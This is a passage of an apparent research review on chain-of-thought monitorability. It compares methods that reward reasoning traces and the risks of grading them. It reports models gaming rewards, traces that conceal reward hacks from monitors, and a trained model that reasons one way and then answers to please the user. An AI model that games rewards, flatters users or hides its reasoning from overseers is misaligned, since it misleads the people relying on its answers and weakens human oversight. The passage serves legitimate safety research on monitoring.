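|---|---:|
| The model's own reasoning | 100.1 |
| Only the answer | 102.7 |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 105.1 |
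| Reasoning about another question, then the answer | −105.9 |

The model's own reasoning already earns 97% of what a bare answer would, so the reward gives the model little incentive either to keep that reasoning or to replace it with a bare answer. The reasoning probably persists because the model already writes that way and, as the researchers suggest, because the constraint favours it. The last row suggests that the model uses more than the stated answer, although irrelevant text could disturb a model in other ways and that score is very uncertain.

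In the earlier study, Anwar and colleagues tested whether a model would exploit the reward if it knew about it, by training GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that described the reward in different ways. When the prompt mentioned that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the model wrote the answer at least twice in 55.1% of traces, compared with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt. They reported no meaningful difference in mutual information, but their estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064 with this hint. Training on the task reward alone gave 0.039, so the hint roughly doubled the gain from the new reward. A judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of responses. Removing copied answers hardly changed the monitorability results in the later study, where the prompts didn't describe the reward.

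### Predicting answers to altered questions

A trace can also help a reader predict what the model would do if the question were different. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Hase and Potts, trains models to write traces of this kind. The method has five steps:

1. Make pairs of questions. In one version, the original contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question omits it. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking for the least of something instead of the most.
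2. Have the model answer both questions.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the original question with its trace and answer, and have it predict the answer to the altered question. A control simulator makes the same prediction without the trace.
4. If the simulator is wrong, have the trained model rewrite its trace, up to ten times, until the simulator is right.
5. Train the model to make the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

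Hase and Potts kept only the related questions on which the simulator's own answer would have differed from the model's. The simulator therefore needs information from the trace to predict the model's answer.

Training produced large gains on cues, measured mainly by g-mean, the square root of the g-mean² described earlier. With GPT-OSS-120B, g-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator caught 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The control simulator's score hardly changed, so the gains came from the traces. The gains extended to cues not included in training.

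In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that a husband had been saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model noted this opinion, presented its verdict as an ordinary moral judgement, and answered no. After training, it first argued in its chain-of-thought that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that the answer should be yes. It then said it would change its response to match the user's view, and again answered no.

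Rewriting traces worked better than sampling many and rewarding the good ones. With rewriting, the score reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On new cues, the score reached 81% with rewriting but levelled off around 67% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. In the researchers' own comparison, the method raised the score by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by five.

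The training barely helped with cues against an option, such as a label marking one choice as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. Cues against an option changed the answer almost as often (18%) as cues in favour of one (22%), so a difference in strength can't explain the gap. The model seems to have learned to report when a cue led it to choose an option, but not when a cue led it to reject one.

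The gains on related questions were small. The advantage of reading the trace rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the logic questions and from 1.5 to 3 points on one of the two ethics sets. On the other ethics set and the legal questions, the control simulator also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without the trace. *Self-CTRL* (2026) found the same side effect when it trained models to match their behavior to their explanations. A predictor that never saw the explanation improved from 73.0% to 78.5%.

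Training a model's explanations doesn't always help a reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations that models gave after unusual behaviour helped five simulators predict what the models would do on altered prompts. The trained explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because they made specific predictions that were often wrong. The difference from Hase and Potts's results may be partly because these explanations were written after the event, whereas traces are not.

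Counterfactual simulation training rewards a trace for helping the simulator predict the model's answers, but doesn't check whether those answers depend on the trace. A trained model may still defer to the user, as the donut example shows, and may still take its answer directly from the user's remark. The swap test in the mutual-information reward does check whether the answer depends on the trace, but not whether the trace reveals why the model chose that answer.

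### Paying for open admissions

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) reward disclosure more directly in *Learning to Be Monitored*. Their prompts contain an influence, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. The reward depends on two judgements, whether the output does what the influence encourages and whether the trace cites the influence as a reason for doing it. The model gains 4 points if both answers are yes, loses 2 if only one is, and gets 0 if neither is.

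Under a prompt that encourages deception, this reward gives 4 points to a model that deceives and openly explains why, but none to a model that answers honestly. Fu and colleagues don't intend to teach deception, and they train on artificial cases, but a developer who used this reward more widely would have to make sure that the model learned to explain itself openly without also learning to deceive.

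With one of the three monitors, the reward raised the monitorability score of Mistral Small 3.2, an open model, from 45.8 to 76.3. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose by 0.8 to 5.8 points, depending on the monitor. Fu and colleagues state that such gains don't establish that the reasoning is more faithful.

They also show that scores of this kind are easy to overestimate. In the earlier example of g-mean², the hint caused 75% of the hinted answers and the monitor flagged 30% of all hinted answers, for an adjusted detection rate of 0.40. That figure assumes that every detection fell on an answer the hint caused. If as many detections as possible fell on answers the model would have given without the hint, the rate is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.07. The true rate could be anywhere between the two.

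### The case for leaving traces alone

Many researchers would rather not reward traces at all. Korbak and colleagues argue that outcome rewards shape a trace only through its contribution to a rewarded output. The trace can therefore contain things that training would discourage in the output itself, such as an intention to misbehave. Rewarding the trace directly also shapes what the model writes there, so the trace may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Penalising traces that disclose a behaviour can remove the disclosure without stopping the behaviour. This is consistent with the small Gemini run described earlier, in which the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose when the reward process had access to the model's thoughts.

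Some developers have accidentally graded reasoning traces during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects enough pressure of this kind to do harm and aims not to grade traces. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a similar error affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The post argues that this significantly reduces confidence in what the model's traces reveal.

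However, leaving traces out of the reward doesn't guarantee that they stay informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions and depended only on the output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to responses that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their traces mostly contained reasoning about staying within it, so the plan in the trace can hardly have determined the length of the output. Averaged over the three tasks, the trained models exploited the reward in 87% of responses, and a monitor reading the traces flagged only 18% of those. Anwar and colleagues also saw traces stop matching outputs on mathematics and theorems when they used the task reward alone.

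Yan and Hewitt raised monitorability by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, without grading the trace. They gave a language model a selection of responses with their rewards, asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added that description to the training prompts. In a task where the reward favoured Gemini's responses over Claude's, the trained model began to state that preference in its traces. The method makes such behaviour visible but isn't designed to stop it.

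The objection to rewarding traces is also stronger for some rewards than for others. A penalty on certain statements gives the model a reason to avoid them, whether or not they are true. The mutual-information reward neither favours nor forbids particular statements, and it uses no monitor whose judgement the model could learn to influence. Conflict between the trace reward and the output reward may matter too. Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues in which traces became less transparent when the two conflicted. The mutual-information reward can conflict with a reward for accuracy, as the case of the single right answer shows, but this conflict is over how varied the answers are, not what the trace may reveal.

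Korbak and colleagues find it plausible that using rewards to supervise a model's reasoning could substantially improve its alignment. They accept that a developer might give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They also suggest that developers consider returning to an earlier version of a model if it becomes less monitorable during training.

That safeguard would also suit models with rewarded traces, as long as the measure of monitorability isn't part of the reward. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their scores for legibility and coverage, because a model that optimises a measure can make it misleading. Anwar and colleagues used those scores only to evaluate their models. They have not yet shown how well the gains survive further training, which would matter most if that training again rewarded only the answers.
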